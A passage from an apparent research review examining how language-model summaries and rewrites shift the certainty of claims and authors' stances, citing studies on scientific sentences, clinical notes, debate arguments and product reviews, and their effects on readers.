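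They graded advice separately, from none through hints to explicit instructions for the public. Among the 213 cases in which the paper, the release or a news story contained some advice, 40% of the releases gave more direct advice than the corresponding paper, or 18% of all 462 releases. The 40% includes both releases that added advice and releases that made existing advice more explicit, so it doesn't show how often press officers turned a tentative suggestion into a recommendation.

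News stories mostly followed the releases. When a release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the stories about it did too, compared with 18% when the release had not. Experts writing for other experts also overstate. According to *Causal language jumps and non-alignments between clinical practice guidelines and original studies*, 27% of 114 causal statements in diabetes guidelines were more strongly causal than any study they cited. These habits can change, though. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) found fewer causal overstatements in later releases.

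When a model drops a "may" from a summary, it is doing something people also do. The useful questions are how often models do this and whether a person given the same task would do better.

### Measuring certainty distortion

The most thorough attempt to answer them is by Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. They imagine a function c that gives the certainty a text expresses as a number from 0 to 1. The change in a single rewrite is then:

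δ = c(rewrite) − c(source)

δ is positive when a rewrite sounds more certain than its source and negative when it sounds less certain. Certainty distortion is the share of rewrites for which δ is not zero.

We can't measure c directly from a sentence, so Belem and colleagues estimate the difference between two texts by asking an LLM judge, GPT-5.4 mini, which one states its main finding more confidently. In one of their examples, a scientific paper began a sentence with "If a birth is a positive life event" and went on to say that the happiness from having a child "may be strongest" when people first experience it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's paraphrase began "Considering birth as a positive life event" and said that the happiness "is strongest during the first experience". The paraphrase changed "may be" to "is" and turned a condition into something the author takes for granted.

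The judge compares such a pair as Text A and Text B, without being told which is the original, and picks one of five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". It then repeats this with the order reversed. If it finds the paraphrase clearly more confident the first time and slightly more confident the second, Belem and colleagues keep the milder answer, +1 on a scale from −2 to +2, and count the pair as an increase. If the two answers favour different texts, the researchers count the pair as unchanged.

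To check the judge, they had 129 people compare 240 pairs in the same way. Agreement among the people was only about 0.25 on Krippendorff's alpha, which is read like Cohen's kappa, so certainty is evidently hard to judge even for careful readers. But the judge's answers correlated better with the average human answer (0.47) than a typical person's did with the average of everyone else's (0.34). The judge is therefore reasonable to use for comparing hundreds of rewrites, though not for settling a dispute about a single sentence.

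The judge also produces false positives. Belem and colleagues tested an earlier version of it on 100 pairs of texts designed to be equally certain. It rated the new text more certain in nine pairs and less certain in four. Some of these pairs may really have differed, since three of the researchers barely agreed when they labelled pairs of this kind. Even so, a distortion rate of about 10% could be mostly noise. The judge did better on pairs with deliberate changes, detecting 91 of 100 increases and 99 of 100 decreases.

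### Single sentences

In the main experiments, five models rewrote one sentence at a time. They paraphrased 397 scientific findings or rewrote them for the *New York Times*, and paraphrased 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports or simplified them for patients. None of these tasks involved summarizing. The table gives the percentages of rewrites that sounded more certain and less certain than the source.

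| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Nearly all of these rates are above the false-alarm rate, but GPT-5.4 nano's 12.5% on simplified X-ray sentences is not. The rates for news-style rewriting are also much higher than the rate for human journalists. When Belem and colleagues ran the judge on journalists' stories about the same scientific findings, it detected a shift in 23.9%. The comparison is rough because the journalists had more context and different instructions.

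Most of the shifts are small. The rates for news-style rewriting fall to between 4.3% and 15.6% when counting only rewrites that are "clearly" more or less confident than the original. A reader may not notice a slight shift in one sentence, but slight shifts in the same direction could add up over a long text.

Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, usually by a factor of 1.5 to 2. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 raised and lowered it about equally often on the scientific sentences, and Llama lowered it more often on the X-ray sentences. Some imbalance would be expected if the sources were mostly hedged, because a very tentative sentence has little room to become more tentative. To rule this out, Belem and colleagues compared equal numbers of very hedged and very confident scientific sentences. Every model except GPT-5.4 nano made 50 to 75% of the hedged sentences more certain,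 but the models made only 20 to 50% of the confident ones less certain.

Larger models were not reliably better. On news-style rewriting, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of sentences, compared with 74.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, but GPT-5.4, at 46.1%, did slightly worse than the smallest model in its family. GPT-5.4 raised certainty in 15.1% of its rewrites and lowered it in 31.0%. On X-ray paraphrases, it raised certainty in 16.2% and lowered it in only 2.8%. Most of the models tested made claims sound more certain on most tasks, but this doesn't hold for language models in general, because a capable model did the reverse on news-style rewriting.

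Newer GPT models may be even more cautious when a prompt encourages caution. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to revise paragraphs from computer science papers to hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the original claims and retracted another 7.9%, compared with 12% and 0.4% for Claude Opus 5.5. When the prompt asked only for polishing, the models added no more unsupported qualifications than the original authors had written themselves. Plainly asking for a summary seems closer to asking for polishing, but nobody has tested whether it has the same effect.

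### Whole abstracts

In their test closest to ordinary summarizing, Belem and colleagues had models either rephrase entire academic abstracts or summarize them in one sentence, using 500 abstracts from 2020. The judge identified the claims that appeared in both the abstract and the model's version and compared how certain they sounded. Depending on the model, certainty changed in 15.0% to 24.8% of these claims. Increases outnumbered decreases by at least 3.1 to 1, and by 11.3 to 1 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

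Shifts were therefore rarer than in the single-sentence tests but much more one-sided. This pattern may not hold for summaries alone, because the figures combine the two tasks, and most of the claims probably come from rephrasing, since a rephrased abstract keeps more claims than a one-sentence summary. If it does hold, readers of many summaries would get a consistently overconfident picture, because few decreases in certainty would offset the increases. Belem and colleagues also didn't check this version of the judge against human readers, and they call the results initial evidence.

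Shortening may account for some of the added certainty, because hedges take up words. In the single-sentence tests, shorter rewrites gained certainty more often. But a word limit doesn't excuse all of it, because several models still raised certainty in about 45 to 55% of the news-style rewrites that were within one word of the source's length. They could do this by choosing stronger verbs. For example, researchers wrote that their studies "provide evidence" that growth factors can make certain wounds regenerate, and Claude Haiku 4.5 changed this to "Scientists have discovered".

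Abstracts may themselves be losing hedges before anyone summarizes them. *SciZoom* found that words such as "may" and "suggest" fell from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words in machine-learning abstracts after language models became widely available, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" stayed level. Authors using models to edit their abstracts could explain this, but so could changing fashions in academic writing. Either way, a summary could keep every hedge in a recent abstract and still contain fewer than a summary of an older one.

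### Rewrites of rewrites

People often read a summary of something that a model has already rewritten. To simulate this, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times, then compared every version with the original sentence.

Most of the change in scientific sentences came in the first round, but X-ray sentences kept becoming more certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of them more certain after one round and 40% after five, while decreases in certainty stayed below 15% for four of the five models. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present". Each step looks small, since "could be" and "may be" are nearly synonyms, but a doctor who sees only the last version would not know that the radiologist was unsure.

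Belem and colleagues suggest that the X-ray sentences may have had more room to change because they contained about three times as many markers of uncertainty per 100 words. Real chains also tend to involve several models and people, which might correct some of the drift or add to it.

### Diagnoses in clinical notes

Medical notes are a good place to study lost hedges because a doctor who writes "possible pneumonia" may want another scan, whereas one who writes "pneumonia" may start treatment. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, collected 1,200 clinical documents and used a rule-based program to find 9,184 pairs of a medical item and a cue, such as "pneumonia" and "possible". They sorted the cues into five levels:

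- certainly absent ("no evidence of")
- probably present ("likely")
- possibly present ("cannot exclude")
- undetermined ("unclear")
- something to check, with no claim either way ("rule out")

Three models from 2025 (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b) then summarized the documents for the next clinician or rewrote them for patients. Du and colleagues measured how many items each text still mentioned and how their cues had changed. The table gives the range across the three models when the prompt had no instruction about uncertainty.

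| Measure | Summary for clinicians | Rewrite for patients |
|---|---|---|
| Items still mentioned | 50–55% | 33–48% |
| Of those, same level of certainty | 43–46% | 34–39% |
| Of those, cue gone and item stated as definite | 38–42% | 43–45% |
| Of those, moved part of the way towards certainty | 5–6% | 4% |
| Of those, moved away from certainty | 2% | 1–2% |

About two in five items mentioned in a summary had lost their cue entirely. Only about 23 to 24% of all items (the first two rows combined) reached the next clinician at their original level of certainty. Much of that loss comes from leaving items out, as summaries normally do. The lost cues are more serious because the next clinician cannot know there was ever any doubt.

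The two-in-five figure is probably too high. Over a third of the pairs (3,233) were at the "certainly absent" level and contained no uncertainty to lose. Du and colleagues don't report results by level, so the rate for real hedges could be higher or lower. Their list of cues also includes "may be" and "might represent" but omits "may have", "might have" and "perhaps". If they scored the models' texts with the same list, a rewrite that told a patient "you might have pneumonia" would count as a definite diagnosis. Plain-language texts for patients often use such phrases, which could explain part of the gap between the two columns.

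Belem and colleagues found much lower rates for X-ray reports. When models paraphrased or simplified whole reports, 2.0 to 5.0% of the sentences shifted in certainty. The rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 was 3.4%, although the same model dropped the cue from 42 to 45% of the items it kept in Du and colleagues' tests.

Much of this gap probably comes from what each study counted. Du and colleagues scored only items with a cue, while Belem and colleagues averaged over all the sentences in a report, including plain ones such as "The right lung is clear". If one sentence in six were hedged and the model changed only hedged sentences, a rate of 3.4% for all sentences would be about 20% of the hedged ones, close to the same model's rate on single X-ray sentences. The rest of the gap may be due to the scoring, since a program with a fixed list misses the hedge in "might have", which a judge that compares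 meanings can recognize. The true rate for hedged diagnoses in summaries could plausibly be anywhere between these figures.

### Which hedges disappear

In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection in Japanese YouTube*, Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026) had Qwen2 7B, a small model from 2024, summarize the transcripts of 74 long medical videos. Conversational hedges, such as the Japanese for "maybe", "kind of" and "I wonder", fell from about 4.6% of the words in the transcripts to 0.9% in the summaries. Formal hedges, such as "probably" and "it is considered that", rose slightly, to 0.5%.

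The summaries used fewer hedges but also fewer words that express certainty, so they sounded more like a textbook than simply more certain. Losing "kind of" may do no harm, since speakers often use it as a filler. But a speaker who says "I wonder" may be guessing, and changing that to "it is considered that" makes the guess sound like a view experts accept. The change of style may matter for spotting bad advice. A model trying to identify the 64 misleading videos missed one from the full transcripts and 32 from the summaries. We can't attribute all of that difference to the lost hedges, because the summaries also dropped emotional language and other clues.

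An older study sorted hedges by meaning instead. Kolagar and Zarcone (2024), in *Aligning Uncertainty*, used five types:

- epistemic, which concern what is known ("It may be raining")
- doxastic, which report a belief ("He believes that the Earth is flat")
- investigation, which say that someone looked into a question
- condition ("If it rains, we'll stay in")
- dynamic, which include necessity ("I have to go")

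The doxastic type of hedge overlaps with attribution. A summary that drops "he believes that" removes both the hedge and the attribution, so it presents one man's belief about the Earth as a fact.

GPT-4 summarized 150 articles, mostly about education, in up to 200 words each. In its summaries, 67% of the expressions of uncertainty had a match of the same type in the most similar passage of the article, but the number of matches was only 49% of the number of such expressions in those passages. GPT-4 also labelled the texts, and linguists found it was right about 80% of the time in a final check, so some of the missing matches may be labelling mistakes.

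Kolagar and Zarcone found 1,425 expressions of uncertainty in the articles and 632 in the summaries, but the summaries were less than a quarter as long, so they had more per 100 words (about 2.7, compared with 1.5 in the articles). GPT-4 may have labelled short texts more thoroughly than long ones, or it may have selected the more tentative parts of the articles. Either way, the number of hedges in a summary is a poor guide to whether it kept the right ones. A summary could add "may" to a firm result, drop it from a guess, and still contain as many hedges as the original.

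### Hedged recommendations

There is enough evidence to say that models often change how certain a descriptive claim sounds without being asked, and that most models raise certainty more often than they lower it. It is unclear how often they do so in ordinary summaries. Nobody seems to have measured the change for hedged recommendations, such as "perhaps the city should fund advice".

The closest evidence is Maida and colleagues' study of how GPT-5 conveys guideline recommendations, but it tested the model's answers rather than summaries. They see a particular risk with weak recommendations, which guideline panels word cautiously on purpose. GRADE, the grading system behind many such guidelines, rates the strength of a recommendation separately from the quality of the evidence. A panel may recommend something weakly because the evidence is poor or because patients differ in what they value.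 In the second case, a summary that turns "we suggest" into "doctors should" overstates the evidence and also hides a choice that the panel meant to leave to patients.

A few of the scientific sentences in Belem and colleagues' study contain recommendations, which models sometimes weakened and sometimes strengthened. One sentence said that lengthening exercise sessions "is recommended" as people get fitter. A model wrote "It is suggested that" people "should aim" for longer sessions. The LLM judge scored this as less certain than the original, while an older classifier scored it as more certain. Both answers are defensible, because "suggested" is weaker than "recommended" but "should aim" is more direct. In another case, researchers described a link between early trauma and violence as "calling for more efficient prevention". Gemini described it as "underscoring the urgent need for improved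 preventative strategies", adding an urgency that the original didn't express. These examples are hand-picked, so they can't show which change is more common.

In Kolagar and Zarcone's figures, recall was lowest for the dynamic type, which includes "have to", at 0.32, and for conditions, at 0.33. Summaries may therefore lose these more often than other hedges. If so, authors have reason to worry about sentences like "The city should fund advice, unless the second trial fails". But the articles contained only 49 conditions, and the dynamic type covers much more than recommendations.

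A proper test would need to score the author's certainty separately from how binding she says a duty is. If she writes "Perhaps the city must pay", the rewrite "Perhaps the city should pay" weakens the duty but keeps her doubt. A judge that checks only which version is more confident could easily miss that change, but would catch the rewrite "The city must pay", which removes her doubt and leaves the duty as strong as before.

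## Do language models soften an author's stance or harden it?

A summary could keep every "may" in an article and still overstate or understate how strongly its author supports a policy. Some researchers have found that language models make positions more extreme, while others have found that models weaken them. Most of them tested writing or editing, so their results may not apply to summaries.

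### Writing an argument and reading it back

*Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for hardening. It used 112 debate propositions, such as "We should increase fuel tax", and five stances: agree strongly, agree, neutral, disagree and disagree strongly. For each combination, a model wrote an argument of up to 100 words that fitted the stance without naming it. A fresh call to the same model, given only the proposition and the argument, then chose the stance the argument seemed to express. Each combination was run 100 times on each of nine models.

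They arranged the results in a transition matrix, a table with a row for each starting stance and a column for each stance that the model read back. Each entry is the probability of moving from the row's stance to the column's, so every row adds up to 1. If no stance ever changed, the diagonal would contain only 1s. The table below gives GPT-5.4's averages, as percentages, for the four stances that take a side, with the columns grouped by what happened to the stance.

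| Starting stance | Unchanged | Same side, stronger | Weaker or neutral | Opposite side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 99.6 | – | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Agree | 14.7 | 77.7 | 0.0 | 7.6 |
| Disagree | 13.6 | 86.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Disagree strongly | 98.2 | – | 0.8 | 1.1 |

When GPT-5.4 classified arguments it had written to express plain agreement, it labeled 14.7% as agreement, 77.7% as strong agreement, and 7.6% as some form of disagreement. It labeled none as neutral. It did better with neutral arguments, labeling 70.3% as neutral and the rest as taking a side.

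The stance preservation rate (SPR) is the average of the diagonal. For GPT-5.4, it is:

SPR = (0.996 + 0.147 + 0.703 + 0.136 + 0.982) / 5 = 0.593

With the standard prompts, the nine models scored from 0.438 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) to 0.686 (GPT-4.1). Choosing stances at random would score 0.2. GPT-5.4, the newest model, came only fourth, but it reached 0.775 with extra reasoning and an instruction to check its work.

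All nine models turned moderate positions into extreme ones more often than the reverse. If the models had simply been bad at judging strength, the two errors should have been about equally common. Some stances were exceptions. For example, Gemma 3n, a small Google model, read 31.5% of its "agree" arguments as neutral and 23.4% as strong agreement.

The SPR gives all five stances equal weight, but real authors aren't spread evenly across them. If 80% of columnists took strong positions and 20% took moderate ones, split equally between the two sides, GPT-5.4 would preserve 82% of their stances. If they all took moderate positions, it would preserve only 14%.

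These figures also describe arguments written by a model, not by a human author. A human author can show mild support with phrases like "on balance" or "the city could consider". The model had 100 words and couldn't name its stance, so it may have just listed reasons in favour, which reads like strong agreement. Some of the drift may therefore occur because mild agreement is hard to express under these rules.

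### What human readers saw

Liu and colleagues asked nine people to label the stance of 100 arguments that GPT-5.4 had written about the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned", with 20 arguments for each stance. The labels were meant to show whether errors came from how GPT-5.4 wrote the arguments or how it read them. It was a writing error if most of the people chose a different stance from the one in the prompt, and a reading error if GPT-5.4's own label then differed from the one most people chose.

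GPT-5.4 both softened and hardened stances. It was supposed to write 20 arguments that agreed with abandoning AI, but people read all 20 as disagreeing. One of them began "AI should not be abandoned, but its use should be approached carefully". People read all 20 arguments written for the "disagree" stance as plain disagreement, as intended, but GPT-5.4 read them all as strong disagreement. People could tell plain from strong disagreement, since they also correctly recognized 19 of the 20 arguments that expressed strong disagreement.

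The reading errors matter more for summaries, because a summarizer starts from someone else's text. But it doesn't have to label the author's stance. It can repeat her call for "strong rules" on AI and let readers judge how strongly she feels, so a model that picks the wrong label might still write a fair summary.

The comparison also covers only one proposition, for which 20 out of 20 arguments came back on the opposite side. Across all 112 propositions, this happened to only 7.6% of GPT-5.4's "agree" arguments. Arguing for abandoning AI may be unusually hard for a model.

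### Essays that took no side

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that heavy use of a language model went with a softer stance. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and let the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked. An LLM then labelled each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among people who relied heavily on the model than among those who wrote alone.

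That is a relative increase, so it doesn't mean that 69% of the essays were neutral. If 30% of the essays in the group without AI had been neutral, the share among heavy users would have been about 51%, and if 10% had been, about 17%. There were also only about 27 heavy users, so a single essay changes their share by nearly four percentage points.

Access to the model was random, but people chose how much to use it. Of the 55 who could use it, 28 used it lightly or not at all, and 12 people refused to have it generate any of their essay. Someone with no firm opinion about money may be more willing to let a model write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. Comparing all 55 with all 45 who could not use the model would avoid this problem, although the light users would dilute any effect.

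Heavy users may also never have told the model what they thought. When one light user asked how money leads to happiness, GPT-4o mini began by calling the relationship "complex and multifaceted". That participant picked out some arguments and wrote a mostly favourable essay, but anyone who had pasted in the answer would have submitted a neutral one. So the experiment mainly shows what models write when nobody gives them a position, whereas a summarizer is given the author's position.

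Abdulhai and colleagues also compared human and AI-written reviews of about 9,000 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, using software to detect which reviews were AI-written. On a scale from 0 to 10, the AI reviews gave an average score of 4.43, and human reviews of the same papers gave 4.13. They call this "a full point higher" in their abstract, but the difference is only 0.3 points, which is too small to support much of a claim about softening.

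### Edits that changed conclusions

In their other experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 essays for or against self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revised the first drafts under several instructions, including one to revise only for grammar.

In one draft, a student argued that the advantages of self-driving cars don't outweigh the disadvantages, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. Asked to fix the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks don't outweigh the benefits and that America isn't ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently. The edit hardened the conclusion by dropping "perhaps", softened it by adding a condition, and reversed the reason for it. The new sentence barely makes sense, because it is unclear why America should wait if the drawbacks don't outweigh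 the benefits.

In another example, a student granted that "both sides make valid points" before favouring the cars. GPT-5 mini made the stance firmer by cutting the concession and writing that "a careful assessment shows" that the benefits outweigh the risks. Another student was excited about Google's cars. Gemini, asked to expand the draft, made the stance vaguer by adding that their adoption "presents a complex dual potential".

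These examples show that editing can change an author's conclusion, but not how often, because the researchers didn't count the changed conclusions. Instead, they used a program to turn each essay into a list of numbers, designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and calculated how far each revision had moved from the original. On one version of this measure, grammar edits moved the essays by only 0.010 to 0.013. When the models also received an expert's feedback on the draft, the distance rose to between 0.033 and 0.042.

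The models were told to correct grammar but were also given feedback criticizing the students' claims, evidence and reasoning, so it isn't surprising that they changed more. The "minimal" edits are even less alarming than they sound, because the prompt was to "rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count".

The edits also made the essays more emotional. General revisions increased positive words by 37 to 54% and negative words by 24 to 38%. An author can therefore sound more passionate about a less definite opinion, and a study that measured only emotion would miss the change in her position.

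### Fewer "shoulds"

In *The Deontic Gap*, Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026) counted words that express obligation in texts by people and language models. The table shows how often these words appeared per 10,000 words, averaged over short narratives and answers to questions.

| Phrase | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| should | 6.1 | 4.6 |
| have to | 5.3 | 1.7 |
| must | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| need to | 4.4 | 5.3 |

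The overall gap was larger in school essays, where students used 52.9 such phrases per 10,000 words and GPT-4o used 25.3. It also appeared in all eleven models that answered requests for personal advice. The researchers think models learned mostly from formal writing, which has fewer phrases like "have to". The human texts included Reddit stories and timed essays by teenagers, so the gap might be smaller if the models were compared with policy reports.

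The table doesn't show that models weaken recommendations. "Must" is stronger than "should", and models used it more than people did in the texts behind the table, though less in short stories. More importantly, none of the tests gave a model an author's "should" and checked whether the model kept it. A summarizer can just copy the word. If a model's habits do affect its summaries, it might replace "the city should fund advice" with "the city needs to fund advice", which is firmer and sounds a little more like a fact about the city.

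### A pull towards one side

A model can also soften some authors and harden others on the same topic. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine models posts that people had written on contested topics, and asked the models to improve them while keeping the writer's voice and meaning. Trained classifiers scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The main analysis included only the edited posts that stayed on the writer's side.

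Gemma 3 12B moved posts about feminism towards "in favour" on average, so supporters tended to sound keener and opponents milder. Whether the model appears to harden or soften opinions therefore depends on which side's posts are tested. The other models behaved similarly on most topics.

The researchers use a simple formula for this kind of pull. If x is the opinion a person wrote, the edited text expresses:

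f(x) = m·x + (1 − m)·ν

Here ν is the opinion the model pulls towards, and m is the weight given to the original opinion. The same pull can soften some stances and harden others. If ν is 0.7 and m is 0.8, a strong supporter at 0.9 moves to 0.86 and sounds less keen, while a mild supporter at 0.6 moves to 0.62 and sounds keener. An opponent at 0.2 moves to 0.30 and sounds less opposed.

Gemma moved posts in favour of both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and of every other topic except atheism, so the shift doesn't have to be political. The prompts asked the model to improve, polish or liven up a post, which may have encouraged positive wording. But the models' opinions may also matter, since the direction of the shift correlated moderately (0.41) with the opinions they expressed when asked directly.

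A model's instructions can also bias its output toward one side. Tsirtsis and colleagues studied a feature on the social network X in which the model Grok explains posts. Grok's explanations supported pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. When the researchers removed a guideline that told Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives if necessary", the difference was no longer statistically significant.

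### A thousand opinions in one summary

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested summaries of many people's opinions at once. In its test of minority views, 18 models summarized 1,000 opinions about tariffs and another 1,000 about how AI changes people's lives. Participants also said whether they thought their view differed from that of most Americans. A small model trained on human ratings then scored, from 0 to 1, how well each summary represented each opinion.

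People who thought they were in the minority got lower scores, by up to 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. For comparison, the overall scores of the 18 models in the study's main test ranged from 0.550 to 0.622. The researchers also used software to pick out opinions with unusual content, such as the idea that tariffs restart useful conversations about race. These scored lower too, by an average of 0.03 for tariffs and 0.04 for AI. When the researchers picked groups of the same size at random, the gap was at most 0.002, so the size of the minority group doesn't explain the result.

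The scores are rough because the scoring model's ratings correlated only moderately with people's (about 0.48). Some gap is also unavoidable, since a short summary can't represent 1,000 people equally well and there is good reason to give more space to common views.

A summary that leaves someone out can make the group sound more united than it is, even though it hasn't softened that person's opinion. If the tenants passage were one of 1,000 submissions to a city on evictions, a summary might report the general support for legal advice without softening it. The author's condition about the second trial could easily disappear, because few other people would have mentioned it.

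### How both can be true

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the models' tasks. GPT-4o mini often wrote a balanced essay when the prompt supplied no opinion. GPT-5.4 usually argued wholeheartedly for whichever side the prompt supplied, and it almost never read its own one-sided arguments as neutral. Summarizing falls between these tasks because the article supplies a side, but the model isn't asked to argue for it.

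The few tests on summaries of single texts mostly point towards softening. Xia and colleagues' browsers toned down slanted articles far more often than they added slant to neutral ones. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that the most common change in framing in summaries of Amazon reviews was from positive to neutral. But both studies measured the slant or framing of a whole text, and the author's stance on a particular proposal could change differently.

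An author's starting point also limits how far a model can shift her stance. Someone who already agrees strongly can't move any higher on a five-point scale, and a furious article has more anger to lose than a calm one. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, found that polishing messages with language models similarly narrowed the range of tones from both ends. Llama 3.1 8B turned "some drunk moron will start another one soon" into "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs". Among mild messages, the more hostile ones still read as somewhat more hostile after polishing, but above a certain level, extra hostility hardly showed. Calm messages came to sound more distressed.

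That study measured tone, and a person can drop her insults without changing her position. It suggests that heavy rewriting isn't the only cause of lost tone. When the researchers translated messages into German and back, about a fifth of the original wording changed, but 89 to 100% of the information about the senders' tone survived. Most of the loss seems to come from trying to make a message presentable, which a plain request for a summary doesn't ask for.

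Finally, some scales miss certain changes in stance. If a model turns "this policy is a disgrace" into "this policy is wrong", Liu and colleagues' test would probably count both versions as strong disagreement, although a measure of anger would show a drop. But a measure of anger would miss a change from "could" to "must". A summary could make both kinds of change, so that the author sounds calmer and more demanding.

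### A comparison that would decide

To settle the question for summaries, researchers would need texts by human authors who hold strong and mild positions on both sides of the same issues. They would ask models to summarize each text, without further instructions. Readers who didn't know which texts were summaries would then rate the author's stance in the originals and the summaries on a fine scale, such as 0 to 100, so that they could rate a summary as stronger than the original even when the original was already strong.

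The result should be a full table like the transition matrix, because an average can hide opposite changes. Four simple hypotheses predict different patterns:

| Author's position | Models soften | Models harden | Models pull towards support | Models level everyone out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly for | weaker | stronger | stronger | weaker |
| Mildly for | weaker | stronger | stronger | stronger |
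| Mildly against | weaker | stronger | weaker | stronger |
| Strongly against | weaker | stronger | weaker | weaker |

Under either of the last two hypotheses, the changes in strength could average out to zero even if every author's position had moved.

A second group of readers should also rate the originals. Errors in ratings near the end of a scale go mostly toward the middle, so careless reading alone would make strong positions look softer. Only a change larger than the difference between the two groups' ratings of the originals would count against the model. Summaries by skilled editors would also be a useful baseline, because any short summary may make a mild position sound stronger by leaving out the reasons for doubt.

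The same models could also polish these texts and write new ones from a description of each author's position. If mild positions hardened when a model wrote from a description but stayed mild in its summaries, Liu and colleagues' result would be about how models argue, and authors would have less reason to worry about it when models summarize their work.

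## Do altered summaries change what readers believe and do?

A summary that turns "should" into "must" misreports its author even if no reader notices. How much harm it does depends on whether it changes what readers believe or do. Researchers have tested this with product reviews, single sentences about health and psychology, and search results that favor one side, but apparently not with opinion pieces.

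### Bad reviews that became good ones

The largest effect comes from *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, which reports that people were "32% more likely" to buy a product after reading a model's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews or summaries of them, for products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. Summary readers said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for readers of the originals. The reported 32% is therefore a difference in percentage points, and summary readers were about 62% more likely to say they would buy.

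Seventy people is a small sample. If each person had judged one product, with 35 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from roughly 11 to 53 points. Participants also only said what they would buy.

The choice of reviews matters more than the sample size. The researchers picked examples in which the summary changed the framing drastically, such as from negative to positive. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a summary reverses the reviewer's verdict, and it would be surprising if that made no difference.

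To find out how often summaries change a review's framing, the researchers had GPT-4o mini label each source and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The framing-change rate is:

φ = (summaries whose label differs from the source's) / (all summaries)

The published average is 26.42%, but few of those changes are reversals. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), breaks the changes down by direction for four small or older models. The table totals that version's figures for 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics.

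| Model | Became more positive | Of which negative to positive | Became less positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.9% | 1.4% | 8.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.5% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.6% | 2.1% | 7.3% |
| Phi-3 mini | 10.7% | 2.2% | 23.8% |

About one summary in 50 turned a negative review into a positive one. Three of the models made reviews more positive about as often as they made them less positive, and Phi-3 mini mostly made them less positive. UC San Diego's explanation that models add "a positive framing" fits the examples in the purchase experiment but not these models' summaries in general.

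Some of the changes may not be distortions. One reviewer liked a tablet's apps and wallpaper, complained about its storage, speakers and battery, and returned it. GPT-4o mini labelled the review neutral but labelled GPT-3.5 Turbo's summary of it negative, although the summary mentions both the praise and the return. A shopper would probably not buy the tablet after reading either.

Summaries that merge many reviews may sound more positive than the reviews themselves. *Soft Deception by Design* found this in AI summaries of hotel reviews, especially for low-rated hotels and those with few reviews. Travellers most need to know about complaints at these hotels.

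AI summaries also raised purchase rates in a field experiment on the travel site Trip.com, reported in *When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews* (Wang, Tong and Dong, 2025). Users read fewer detailed reviews and looked at more hotels. But the experiment compared having a summary with having none, so even perfectly accurate summaries could have raised purchases by saving people time.

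Reviewers may change their behaviour too. In *The Effect of Review Summary*, Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that users wrote fewer and shorter reviews after a review platform introduced AI summaries. The drop was mainly in strongly negative reviews, particularly of lower-status hotels. If people who had a terrible stay stop writing about it, even a faithful summary of the remaining reviews will be too positive.

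### "Works" and "worked"

A much smaller change turns "legal advice kept tenants in their homes" into the generic "legal advice keeps tenants in their homes". *Generics in science communication* tested how people read such sentences, using 18 conclusions from psychology and medical journals. The participants were 192 laypeople with at most an undergraduate degree and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees. They saw each conclusion as a generic, in the past tense, or hedged with "might" or "the study suggests that". They rated it on five-point scales for how widely it applied, how credible it was, and how likely they were to follow it up, share it or use it (its "impact").

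The table shows how the average rating changed when a generic became one of the other forms. The averages also include ratings by ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek.

| Rating | Past tense instead of generic | Hedged instead of generic |
|---|---|---|
| How widely it applies | −0.36 | −0.30 |
| Credibility | +0.05 | −0.14 |
| Impact | −0.05 | −0.07 |

Putting a result in the past tense made it sound narrower and, if anything, slightly more credible, so an author who writes "reduced" instead of "reduces" is unlikely to lose credibility.

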